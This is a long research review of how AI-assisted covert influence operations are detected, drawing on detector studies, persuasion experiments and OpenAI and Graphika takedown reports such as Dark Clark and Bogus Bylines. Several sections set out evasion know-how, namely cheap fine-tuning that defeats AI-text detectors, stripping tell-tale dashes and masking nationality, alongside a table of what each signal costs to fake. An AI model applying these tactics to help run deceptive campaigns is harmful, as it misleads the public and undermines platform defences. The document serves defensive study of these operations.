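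*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly everything the site had published and analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September the operators copied articles word for word, mostly from the Gateway Pundit, a partisan American site, and the Russian state outlet RT, changing at most the name of the original source. After that date the wording was new, though many articles had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories published elsewhere on the same day. On the first day of this change, one article carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

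Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the earlier period. Subjects also became more varied, as the average diversity score went from 0.29 to 0.45. Wack and colleagues then used a language model to score how strongly each article concerned particular subjects. Between June and October, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. Both increases remained after they controlled for coverage of Ukraine and of Israel, where war had begun that October.

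The researchers did not measure emotion, and their results show why a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. Publishing more articles about guns and crime would raise the fear score from a word list, whatever the tone of the articles. The operators changed their sources at the same time, from the Gateway Pundit and RT to Fox News and a range of Russian state media. An increase in fear words in October could therefore come from the subjects, the sources, the model or the instructions.

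AI also helped the operators choose stories. Leftover notes show that a model scored possible source articles for importance. It gave 75 to both an article about alleged abuses by the US tax authority and one about a threat to police officers. An operation could therefore arouse fear or anger by choosing alarming subjects and reporting them in plain language, and a detector based on tone would miss this.

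Wack and colleagues also tested whether the AI-written articles were less persuasive. They showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from a set of twenty, ten published before the switch to AI and ten after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The older articles persuaded slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The operators could therefore publish more than twice as much without a clear loss of persuasion. The survey did not vary tone, so it cannot show whether the cynicism the operators asked for made the articles more persuasive.

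Researchers could test emotion better by comparing each AI-written DC Weekly article with the story the model had rewritten, using a classifier that works equally well on human and AI text. Because both articles report the same events, the difference in scores would show how much emotion the rewriting added. The difference could be small because the stories from Fox News may already use angry language.

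The articles from before September 2023 are almost exact copies. A DC Weekly article would therefore get the same emotion score as its Gateway Pundit original, so the score could not show which site was running a covert operation. The copies could differ consistently in tone from their originals only after the operators began using a model to rewrite the stories.

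## Detectors against models fine-tuned to imitate social media users

CopyCop's operators steered a general-purpose model with written instructions. An operator can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen examples, such as real social media posts. A fine-tuned model picks up the style of its examples and needs few instructions. If it also picks up their emotional tone, an AI-text detector and an emotion score could both fail to detect its posts.

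### Half a million synthetic posts

In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) took the position of a moderately skilled operator who wants to fake a crowd of supporters. The operator's posts need not contain a false claim, because the deception is about who is posting, so fact-checkers may find nothing to correct.

The researchers started from 11,000 human tweets, 1,000 on each of 11 disputed topics such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. The tweets all date from before March 2022, so language models are unlikely to have written many of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and two small Llama models from Meta then produced 505,159 posts on the same topics. Some prompts asked a model to reword a human tweet or write ten variations on it. Others only briefly described a topic and a stance, which the researchers consider closer to what an operator would do.

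They also fine-tuned each model on 800 or 2,000 tweets from 2019 about random subjects. Fine-tuning took ten minutes to three hours and cost 3 cents to $26 per model.

Fine-tuning removed most of the visible differences between AI and human tweets. Dawkins and colleagues measured each difference on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every AI tweet has more of a feature than every human one. GPT-4o scored 0.92 for emojis before fine-tuning and 0.05 after, and its score for length fell from 0.60 to 0.08. Hashtags were an exception, since GPT-4o used more than humans before fine-tuning (0.26) and fewer after (−0.29).

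The researchers then tested detectors on sets of tweets, half of them written by people, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The trained detector in the table is a RoBERTa classifier trained on posts from the same model it was tested on. GPTZero, the commercial detector, had no such training. The fine-tuned models are those trained on 2,000 tweets.

| Model that wrote the posts | Trained detector: ordinary model | Trained detector: fine-tuned model | GPTZero: ordinary model | GPTZero: fine-tuned model |
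|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 99.0% | 83.8% | 82.2% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 99.2% | 80.3% | 91.2% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.7% | 74.1% | 97.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 71.6% | 94.5% | 49.4% |

GPTZero was no better than guessing on any fine-tuned model. Even the trained detector, despite an advantage no platform would have, was right only 71.6% of the time on the fine-tuned GPT-4o. If its errors fell equally on human and AI tweets, a flag would multiply the odds that a tweet was AI-written by about 2.5, compared with about 1,000 for the ordinary GPT-4o.

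People did little better than GPTZero. Dawkins and colleagues asked 250 online workers to classify tweets as human-written or AI-written. The workers were right 61.2% of the time when the AI tweets came from ordinary GPT-4o and 53.9% when they came from the fine-tuned version.

### When the operator keeps the model private

A defender would not normally have posts known to come from an operator's private model, so Dawkins and colleagues trained the RoBERTa detector on one model's posts and tested it on another's. Detectors trained on ordinary models were right only 50–56% of the time on fine-tuned ones. Detectors trained on a different fine-tuned model did better. On the GPT-4o fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets, for example, a detector trained on posts by the version fine-tuned on 800 scored 69.4%, against 71.9% for one trained on the 2,000-tweet model's own posts. (The 71.9% differs slightly from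 the table because it comes from a separate run.) Across the eight fine-tuned models, the best substitute detector scored 2.5 to 8.2 points lower than one trained on the model being tested.

The researchers conclude that detection is not feasible if the operator keeps the model private. Their results suggest that fine-tuning causes most of the drop in detection performance and that secrecy adds a smaller one. However, they trained all the fine-tuned models on the same collection of tweets. A real defender would not know which posts the operator had used, so secrecy would probably reduce performance more than it did in this experiment.

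Detectors that use a language model to calculate how probable a text's words are had the same weakness. They are usually scored by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random AI text above a random human one, with 0.5 for guessing. On posts from the fine-tuned Llama 3, the best of these detectors had an AUC of 0.80 when it used that same model for the calculation, 0.69 with the ordinary Llama 3, and 0.67 with a version fine-tuned on fewer tweets. On posts from the fine-tuned GPT-4o models, no detector the researchers tried scored above 0.56.

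Human tweets reworded by GPT-4o were much easier to detect than tweets from fine-tuned models. The trained detector was right 90.0% of the time on tweets reworded once and 94.0% on tweets reworded three times, perhaps because each round removed more of the human wording. Recall can collapse when the original text is AI-written, as it did when Alsadhan ran AI tweets through QuillBot.

### Short posts and newer detectors

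In studies from 2026, existing detectors failed on short imitations of real posts. Zhou and Zhan (2026), in *CrisisFake*, took 3,000 human posts about nine disasters and had a fine-tuned Qwen model write a new post from the facts in each. They tested 14 combinations of three general detection methods with several underlying language models, and the AUCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.52. Most combinations rated the human posts as slightly more machine-like than the AI posts. They then used posts about other disasters to set thresholds that should wrongly flag about 5% of human posts. The best combination caught 3.6% of the AI posts and flagged 5.5% of the human ones, so a flag was slight evidence that a person wrote the post.

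Retraining a detector on disaster posts raised its AUC to 0.82, but Zhou and Zhan were suspicious of the gain. Their data cleaning had left a stray retweet marker in 10.8% of the AI posts and none of the human ones. A crude classifier that used only such markers, hashtags, dashes and length separated the original human posts from the plain AI versions with an AUC of 0.78. The retrained detector scored 0.73 on the same task, and 0.59 after they removed the markers and retrained it.

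In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two models imitate 6,326 real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, using a description of each user and sometimes their earlier conversations. Existing detectors had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.70 on this data. Detectors trained on it reached 0.97, and the best scored 0.92 even on messages of under 50 characters. But the density of links was 4.2% in the real messages and 0.6% in the imitations, so part of the success may come from differences like this one, which is a reason for caution about any detector that does well on the collection it learned from.

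The researchers had a better test in Fox8-23, a collection of tweets from real AI-driven accounts that none of their detectors had seen in training. The best AUC for single messages was 0.72. Averaging the scores of all the messages from an account raised it to as much as 0.99, and 20 messages per account were enough for about 0.97. This result supports Li and colleagues' earlier proposal to pool short texts in a similar way. The accounts in Fox8-23 were easy to detect, though, because their operators had let the model post messages that revealed it was an AI, and the models behind them are now old.

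Pooling an account's posts might also work against fine-tuned models. If a detector judged each post correctly 71.6% of the time and its mistakes were independent, a majority vote over 21 posts would be right about 98% of the time. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a person who writes like the model does so in every post. Trokhymovych and colleagues did not include fine-tuned models, which they thought too expensive for wide use. Fine-tuning costs $26 or less per model, so this seems doubtful for a model that imitates a platform's general style, though it may be true of training a separate model for each impersonated user.

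Detection is also harder because "AI-written" can be defined in different ways. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, collected texts that people and models had written together, with a full record of the edits. Detectors often worked for one definition of AI-written text but not for others. Influence operations produce this kind of mixed text when their staff edit a model's drafts.

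### Whether the imitation includes the emotion

Fine-tuning adjusts a model until it predicts the next word of its examples well. If a third of the posts in a forum are angry, a model fine-tuned on them should produce angry posts at about that rate, on the subjects that anger the forum's members. Posts from an operation that used such a model would have emotion scores close to those of the members' posts, so the scores would do little to distinguish them.

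Dawkins and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this. They counted offensive words but did not use an emotion word list. The ordinary GPT-4o used slightly fewer offensive words than people did (−0.11 on the scale above), and the fine-tuned version used about as many (0.02).

In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on 5,000 examples of political replies on X, separately in English and German, and compared its replies with those of the ordinary model and of real users. The ordinary model's English replies expressed positive emotion much more often than people's did. Fine-tuning raised the score on a combined measure of emotion, sentiment and topic, where 1 is a perfect match with the human replies, from 0.975 to 0.982 in English and from 0.970 to 0.987 in German. A classifier that sorted replies into human, ordinary and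 fine-tuned was also worse at recognising the fine-tuned ones, with an F1 of 0.64 in English against 0.80 for the ordinary model's replies.

These gains look small because the ordinary model already scored 0.97, which left little room for improvement. The measure also compares averages, so a community with a few furious members and many calm ones can have the same average anger as a model that is mildly irritated in every post. A detector could still tell them apart.

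Other results suggest that models imitating users still differ from them in the emotion they express. In Pagan and colleagues' tests, a trained classifier recognised most replies from models in their best set-ups, usually with 75–85% accuracy before any selection among several drafts. Differences in positive emotion persisted on X and Bluesky, and in negative emotion on Reddit. The mixed effects of fine-tuning in that study seem to contradict Dawkins and colleagues' results, but Pagan's prompts already included ten of the user's own replies, whereas Dawkins's had only a description of the topic. An example in the prompt has some of the same effect as fine-tuning. In Dawkins's tests, the trained detector's accuracy on the ordinary GPT-4o fell from 99.9% to 86.7% when the prompt included a human tweet to vary.

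*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) reports that models given a user's past tweets in the prompt tended to write replies more toxic than that user's typical tweet. An influence operation that prompted models this way might stand out as more hostile than the people it imitated. The models were not fine-tuned, so the result may not apply to fine-tuned ones.

Emotional language can change whether an AI-text detector flags a post. Zhou and Zhan rewrote each of their AI posts to express fear, sadness, anger or hope while keeping the facts. In all six combinations for which they give separate results, the detector flagged fewer of the emotional versions. The share flagged fell from 3.0% to 1.1% in one combination and from 3.2% to 1.6% in another. None of these detectors was useful on either version, though both were AI-written. A platform that combined an emotion score with an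 AI-text score could not treat them as independent evidence, since emotion may lower the AI-text score.

None of these studies tested the question directly, and no other study appears to have done so. A direct test would require fine-tuning a model on one community's posts, comparing the full spread of anger, fear and moral-emotional words in its output with that in new posts by the same community, and measuring how much accuracy an operation detector that uses emotion features loses on the model's posts. Without such a test, it is reasonable to expect that fine-tuning defeats emotion features, but the evidence only partly supports this.

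### What a calmer post costs

An operator without a fine-tuned model could remove emotional words, but its posts would reach fewer people. If each moral-emotional word raises sharing by 12%, a post that loses two of them keeps 1/1.12², or about 80%, of its expected shares. The interval around that estimate runs from 6%, at which the post would keep 89%, to 19%, at which it would keep 71%.

The lost shares are a real drawback of hiding only if the wording itself causes the sharing, which is still disputed, and if the operator needs strangers to pass the posts on. Some operators don't need that. Storm-1516 pays people with large followings to post its videos, and CopyCop's background articles only have to make a site look genuine. An operator who needs the shares could make up the loss by publishing 25% more posts, which is cheap when a model writes them but gives investigators more material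 to compare.

Most operators would probably have to remove fewer than two emotional words from a post to escape an emotion-based detector, because the post only needs to resemble the posts around it. In Simchon and colleagues' closest comparison, polarised words were about two percentage points more common in the Russian tweets than in the American ones, a difference of less than half a word in a 20-word tweet. If the gap in moral-emotional words were similar, closing it would reduce expected shares by about 5%. An operator posting in an angry community might not have to remove any emotional words.

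### Facts against emotion

Operators may also want to change minds, and several large experiments suggest that emotional or moral appeals are not the best way for a language model to do it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with models trying to persuade them, and randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies to each conversation. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Moral reframing, which adapts an argument to the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction.

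The strategies that put more checkable claims into a conversation tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per claim, so an operator's calm, fact-heavy message could persuade at least as well as a heated one. Models may already lean toward calm, factual messages. *Mind What You Ask For* found that they preferred rational persuasion by default, with some anger and sadness mixed in.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured whether people signed a real petition after a conversation with a model. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, instructing the model to use facts worked well for changing attitudes but gave no advantage in getting signatures. In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, the fact-based one raised signing by 16.2 points, the least of the eight. A combination of all the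 strategies did best, at 23.7 points. Arousing emotion was not among the top three, so its effect was between 16.2 and 20.6 points. An operator seeking signatures who replaced emotional appeals with facts would therefore have lost at most 4.4 points, and could have avoided that loss by choosing another strategy, such as helping people plan when and how they would sign.

These results apply only loosely to influence operations. The participants were paid to hold a conversation, whereas most operations publish posts that people scroll past. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also tested a single 200-word message, and a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive. They did not test whether facts are also more persuasive than moral appeals in such messages. A model prompted to use facts can still use angry wording, so the experiments compare strategies rather than the amount of emotion in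 the text.

Covert persuasion may be weak whatever its tone. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an open conversation with a chatbot moved people's views on a universal basic income by 0.36 standard deviations, a sizeable effect for one sitting. A chatbot that covertly made the same kind of argument during everyday use for eight weeks had little effect. The experiment tested a personal assistant, not a network of false accounts, but it suggests that getting people's attention is a bigger problem for an operator than choosing between angry and evidence-based messages.

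Replacing outrage with factual claims also exposes an operator to fact-checking. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Fact-checkers can disprove invented statistics, and the same false figure on twenty accounts could link those accounts.

### What each signal costs to fake

Dawkins and colleagues, and Zhou and Zhan, all recommend combining text with evidence about accounts and networks. The reasons are accuracy and the difficulty of faking that evidence. A signal stays useful only if it is harder for operators to fake than for honest users to produce. An honest user builds up a five-year posting history through ordinary use, but an operator has to wait or buy someone else's account. No study seems to have compared the time and money these signals require, so the table is a judgement,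 apart from the price of fine-tuning.

| Signal | What faking it takes | Likely cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | One instruction to the model | Almost nothing, plus perhaps 5–20% of shares |
| Vocabulary and style | Fine-tuning on real posts | 3 cents to $26 per model |
| Account history | Years of plausible activity, or existing accounts | Time or money for every account |
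| Coordinated timing | Accounts that act separately | Loss of the sudden burst that makes support look widespread |
| Infrastructure | Separate hosting, registration and payment for each site | Money and care for every site, and one slip can link them all |

Once an operator has written an instruction or trained a model to imitate users' tone and style, using it for ten thousand accounts takes little more work than using it for ten. Building account histories and infrastructure takes more work as the operation grows. Operators also can't easily give up coordinated timing, because coordination is often the purpose of the operation, and accounts that never support one another don't look like a movement. The tight coordination that Ferrara found among operation accounts is therefore more useful to a detector than a similar difference in anger would be.

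A signal that is hard to fake can still be inaccurate. New accounts mostly belong to new users, and campaigners who act openly also post together, like the supporters of the Quaker ceasefire appeal that Elmas and colleagues found. A good signal has to be both rare among legitimate accounts and hard to remove, and emotional tone is neither. It can still catch an operator who makes no effort to hide it, but a platform that relied on it would lose the signal as soon as operators learned of the rule.

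## How AI-assisted operations were found, from takedown reports

In a takedown report, a company publicly describes an operation whose accounts it removed or banned. OpenAI has published such reports since February 2024 and had exposed 30 covert influence operations by October 2026. Graphika, a company that maps online networks, publishes its own investigations. In these cases, investigators identified the operations mostly from the operators' prompts, internal paperwork, copied websites and accounts that acted together. Emotional language was a useful clue in one case, where the anger did not fit the subject.

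The reports explain why a company attributes accounts to an operation better than they explain how it first noticed them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which covers two Chinese campaigns, does not explain what drew attention to the accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) has only one sentence about this, stating that the inquiry began with AI-generated social media posts. An emotion score could have raised early suspicion without being mentioned in the reports.

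### Who can see what

| Observer | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Company that runs the language model | Prompts and their language, uploaded documents, signs that a user is hiding their location | What becomes of the text, unless its staff find it online |
| Social media platform | Accounts, creation dates, logins, who reposts whom | Prompts, and activity on other platforms |
| Outside researcher | Public posts, their timing, profile pictures, website registrations | Logins, and prompts unless an operator leaks them |

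An emotion score needs only the text, so it appeals most to outsiders, who have the least other evidence. The company that runs the model has little need for one because it can see the prompts. A request for forty indignant comments from forty invented Americans is much better evidence of an influence operation than the comments' emotional tone.

Prompts can be ambiguous too. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that much of the activity it investigates falls into a grey zone, where a request to translate a text or build a website could be innocent or part of an abusive operation. It therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging isolated requests.

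Operators also spread their work over several models. OpenAI found a Russian operation, Stop News, using ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed intended for other models. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, exposed an operation and published enough detail for OpenAI to connect it to an actor OpenAI had banned the year before.

AI companies can't see the prompts sent to models that run on an operator's own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese programme of "cyber special operations" with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run, mostly Chinese AI models. OpenAI learned about it because one participant, whom it linked to Chinese law enforcement, used ChatGPT to edit the programme's status reports.

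### Dark Clark and its paperwork

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers a Russian operation and an Iranian one. OpenAI called the Russian operation Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators hired local researchers under Clark's name, paid their salaries and directed their work. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre, many with original research. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

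Neither an AI-text detector nor an emotion detector would have helped with those articles. People wrote much of the material in good faith, so an AI-text detector should not have flagged it, and research on the Indian diaspora is unlikely to score high for anger.

Other parts of the operation targeted people's emotions. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) describes fake audio clips in which the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators released another fake clip, in which an employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare a state of emergency and shut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. Like the remark about the reservoir guard in the first section, such a claim can frighten people without using fearful words.

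The operators' most successful deception relied on an email in which they posed as Lima's education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine. The events were to feature Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. After a Polish report on it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The email probably sounded like any other instruction from an education office. The anger came from real Poles writing under their own names, so a detector that searched for angry text would have flagged them instead of the operators.

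The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior whom OpenAI could not identify. They also used it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but in the majority of cases OpenAI did not see them generate campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports covered wage scales, hiring and firing at the Social Research Center, which led OpenAI to conclude that the Russians probably controlled it. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had used AI as a shortcut and that it "helped get them caught".

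Dark Clark's sponsor is less certain. The operators prompted in Russian and used VPNs, services that hide a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. They asked far more about Politology than about any other Russian organisation. Politology grew out of the influence network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who financed the Internet Research Agency, and an investigation in February 2026 reported that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken it over. The operators also claimed credit for stunts that others had attributed to Politology, including an invented story that Argentina's president had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. However, these claims are weak evidence because the operators also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI did not name a sponsor.

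Internal paperwork also appears in the Chinese cases. OpenAI found one 2025 operation using ChatGPT for what looked like performance reviews. Its operators also wrote dozens of critical comments about a Taiwanese game that imagines resistance to the Chinese Communist Party, then a long article claiming the game had met a widespread backlash. Measuring the hostility in those comments would only have made the backlash seem real.

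### Why Dark Clark ranked so high

OpenAI rates an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, a six-category scale that Ben Nimmo, later an investigator at OpenAI, designed for the Brookings Institution in 2020. The rating depends on how far the material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it.

| Category | How far the material travels | Operations with this rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform and one community | Two Chinese campaigns, June 2026 |
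| 2 | Several platforms or several communities, but not both | Bogus Bylines (Iran), comments |
| 3 | Several platforms and several communities | The false think tank of August 2026, at the lower end |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Bogus Bylines, articles |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people respond to it or repeat it | Dark Clark |
| 6 | A change of policy, other concrete action or a call to violence | None of these |

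Few of the operations OpenAI tracks rate above Category 2, and Dark Clark was the first Category 5 operation it had disrupted. NPR attributes the rating to the Polish politician's response, while Johnson points more generally to the fact-checks and official denials the operation provoked.

The rating describes the furthest point an operation's material reached. It does not measure how many people saw the material or changed their minds, and a single remark by a politician can raise it. OpenAI also wrote that the Bandera deception "both fed on, and fed into, historical tensions between Ukrainians and Poles", so something else would probably have set off some of the reaction.

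To get a higher rating, an operator needs the right people to carry the message, and emotional wording does little to recruit them. In its review of 30 operations, OpenAI found that those that placed material in real news outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. OpenAI's first report on influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), found no significant increase in audience due to the company's services. When it was published, Nimmo said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2024) that AI helped operators with volume and translation but did not solve their main problem, distribution.

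In the February 2026 report, some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI thinks the popularity of the posting account was one of the main reasons. If a popular account got 1,000 times the views of an obscure one for similar posts, and each moral-emotional word raised views by 12%, as it seems to raise shares, the obscure account's post would need about 61 extra such words to get as many views.

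### Seven journalists and one group of accounts

In the October 2026 report, OpenAI called the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long English articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran, and to draft emails pitching the articles to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, published from July 2025 to October 2026. Output rose after the war began in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

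At least 21 of the articles, under four of the names, appeared in the Middle East Monitor, a British outlet that has since taken down the author pages. One persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American site, where anyone can publish without prior review. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers. The articles often drew few comments or reactions, so their Category 4 rating reflects where they appeared more than how many people responded.

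The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies. They used the same model for the articles and comments, on overlapping subjects, but received a 4 for the articles and a 2 for the comments. Linvill thinks AI made the articles sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, and that an Iranian operation would have found this much harder a few years earlier.

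OpenAI could see a cluster of accounts that seemed to originate in Iran, prompted mainly in Persian, connected through VPNs and wrote on behalf of seven people. None of these signals was in the published text, and an editor who received a pitch saw only one freelance writer with good English. OpenAI judged that the operators resembled a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, but could not identify the firm or its client.

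The published accounts describe the articles' subject but do not measure their tone. A researcher could measure it, because the seven names and some of the outlets are public. Articles about the war by other contributors to the same outlets in the same months would be a close comparison, since they went to the same editors. An emotion score could not have picked out the Iranian articles if they were no angrier than these, and an anger detector would have rated them less suspicious if they were calmer.

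### A think tank that copied its research

In August 2026 OpenAI banned a group of accounts, very likely in Russia, that promoted the International Burke Institute. The institute called itself an expert community, gave an address in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably. Its website claimed well-known scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the list also included at least three of the American think tank's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

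OpenAI's investigators checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, sometimes with the wrong author's name. One article on migration, for example, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. An emotion score would have been useless for detecting the copying, because a copied academic article has the same tone as the original, but a search for duplicate text would have exposed it quickly.

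The institute's reports on individual countries were critical and sometimes polemical, and one on France said that the country had been "opened like a safe". Such language is unusual in a scholarly index, so the contrast with the surrounding articles might have made a reader suspicious. But many real think tanks have strong political views, and OpenAI relied on other evidence.

Some of that evidence was in the language. One article called Germany's former governing coalition of red, yellow and green parties the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages, so OpenAI inferred that the article was machine-translated from a Slavic language. The operators had told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian, but they used it mainly for short posts promoting the site. The institute's articles did not come from OpenAI's models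 and still contained traces of Russian. Ghanem and colleagues' classifier, which recognised the Internet Research Agency mostly by its grammar, might still have caught this operation's website, but probably not its AI-written comments.

The request to sound less Russian made the comments harder for outsiders to recognise, but anyone at OpenAI who read the request would have learned that the user was Russian and wanted to hide it.

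The same operators wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which routinely criticised Ukraine, the EU and the German government. They also made logos for about a dozen such channels, which generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, more than the institute's own accounts. OpenAI did not name a sponsor, and could not determine how the Russian accounts were connected to a handful of people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

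### Outrage at a Grinch

Emotion came closest to being a signal in Graphika's investigation. Its report, *The “OrdinAIry People” Who Couldn’t Steal Christmas* (2025), describes over 500 Telegram accounts that Graphika discovered in late 2024 and that were still active a year later. The accounts posed as ordinary people, such as Americans living near the southern border or Arab immigrants to the United States, and likely used language models to write pro-Russian replies. Graphika did not name a sponsor.

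In December 2024 a Telegram channel about migration from Latin America posted a video of a Peruvian police officer dressed as the Grinch for a drug raid. Within minutes the network had posted 28 replies, presenting the raid as a sign that the US government had the wrong priorities. Some of the replies mentioned Ukraine. Under a skincare advertisement, the same accounts posted 45 comments about US immigration policy and the war between Israel and Hamas. In Moldova, part of the network blamed the president for bad weather.

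Graphika attributes these errors to prompts that gave the model a list of grievances but took little account of the post it was answering. Angry replies are common in political channels, so the level of anger would not have exposed the accounts. The replies looked strange because their anger did not fit the post. A detector could measure this mismatch by scoring a reply's tone and subtracting the average tone of other replies to the same post. A furious reply would then score high under a comic video and close to zero under news of an air strike.

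It is unclear how much such a measure would add. A comment about Gaza under a skincare advertisement is off topic whatever its tone, so comparing the subjects of the comment and the post would catch it without an emotion score. The speed of the 28 replies is another clue. Real people also bring their grievances into unrelated discussions, and Graphika gives no figures for how often they do so in these channels. An operator could also remove the mismatch by giving the model the whole post and telling it to match the mood.

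Graphika also found accounts that shared profile pictures, changed their profiles at the same time and used similar phrasing. Some had accidentally posted the prompt along with the reply. Users noticed something was wrong on their own, and one wrote, "I'm so fed up with the bots, where is the admin." Administrators deleted posts and banned accounts, which limited the network's impact. These users knew their channel and read each reply in context, which an emotion classifier that scores one message at a time does not do. We don't know how accurate they were, though, because people also call sincere opponents bots.

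### Anger about electricity bills

In the Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026, by contrast, the emotion suited the subject. In one, which OpenAI called Data Center Bandwagon, operators posed as Americans and complained on X that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. The posts linked to real news stories about power prices, and the images presented ordinary people as subsidising AI companies. OpenAI called the wider debate legitimate and acknowledged that operators exploit sincerely held beliefs.

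OpenAI relied on Chinese-language prompts, VPN use and an uploaded report about evading platforms' detection systems, rather than on resentment of data centres. A detector that flagged such resentment would also have flagged the residents whom the operators were imitating. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably worked for a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients.

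In the other campaign, Tech and Tariffs, a user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. Accounts from this campaign and from a group spreading false claims about a ChatGPT data leak also quoted the same post within a few hours of one another. All had appeared in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X suspended them independently of OpenAI's assessment.

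OpenAI rated the activity Category 1, and most posts had little or no visible engagement. The company still published a 14-page report on it because the operators were attacking AI infrastructure and OpenAI itself, not because of the operation's tone or reach.

### Video and sound

Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed AI-assisted operations for Graphika in *Cheap Tricks* (2025) and found that operators often used AI to produce polarising or sensational material, usually of poor quality and with little organic reach. The review is evidence that emotional content is common in these operations, but it did not compare them with ordinary accounts. The signs of inauthenticity it lists are mostly technical, such as broken text, watermarks on profile pictures and presenters whose lips do not match their words. In one Chinese network, the address of an image file contained a prompt for an image generator.

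A text measure cannot capture much of this material. Shadow Play, a pro-China network on YouTube, had at least 30 channels with 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Its videos combined an AI-generated voice-over with stock footage and sensational titles, and argued that China was outdoing the United States in technology and trade. An emotion classifier could score the titles and a transcript, but it would miss whatever the voice, pictures and music added. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy say the videos failed to gain organic engagement despite their views, so Shadow Play does not show that such material influences people. The fake recordings in Bolivia and Ecuador are better examples of what a text measure would miss, because officials or fact-checkers felt obliged to respond to Dark Clark's claims.

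### What operators changed

Operators have mostly tried to hide their nationality, their use of AI and the links between their accounts. The Burke Institute's operators tried to hide that they were Russian. The operators of the Tech and Tariffs campaign often asked for large batches of short comments in a colloquial tone. A scam network that OpenAI described in October 2025 either asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its text or deleted them by hand, apparently because people online had been discussing the dash as a sign of AI writing. The same trick works equally well for influence operations.

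OpenAI's accounts don't show any of these operators asking for less anger. That fits the view that few investigators were looking for anger, since operators have no reason to hide a signal that nobody uses. In laboratory tests of emotional rewriting, neutral versions evaded detection best, so operators could use this tactic, but they have not yet visibly done so.

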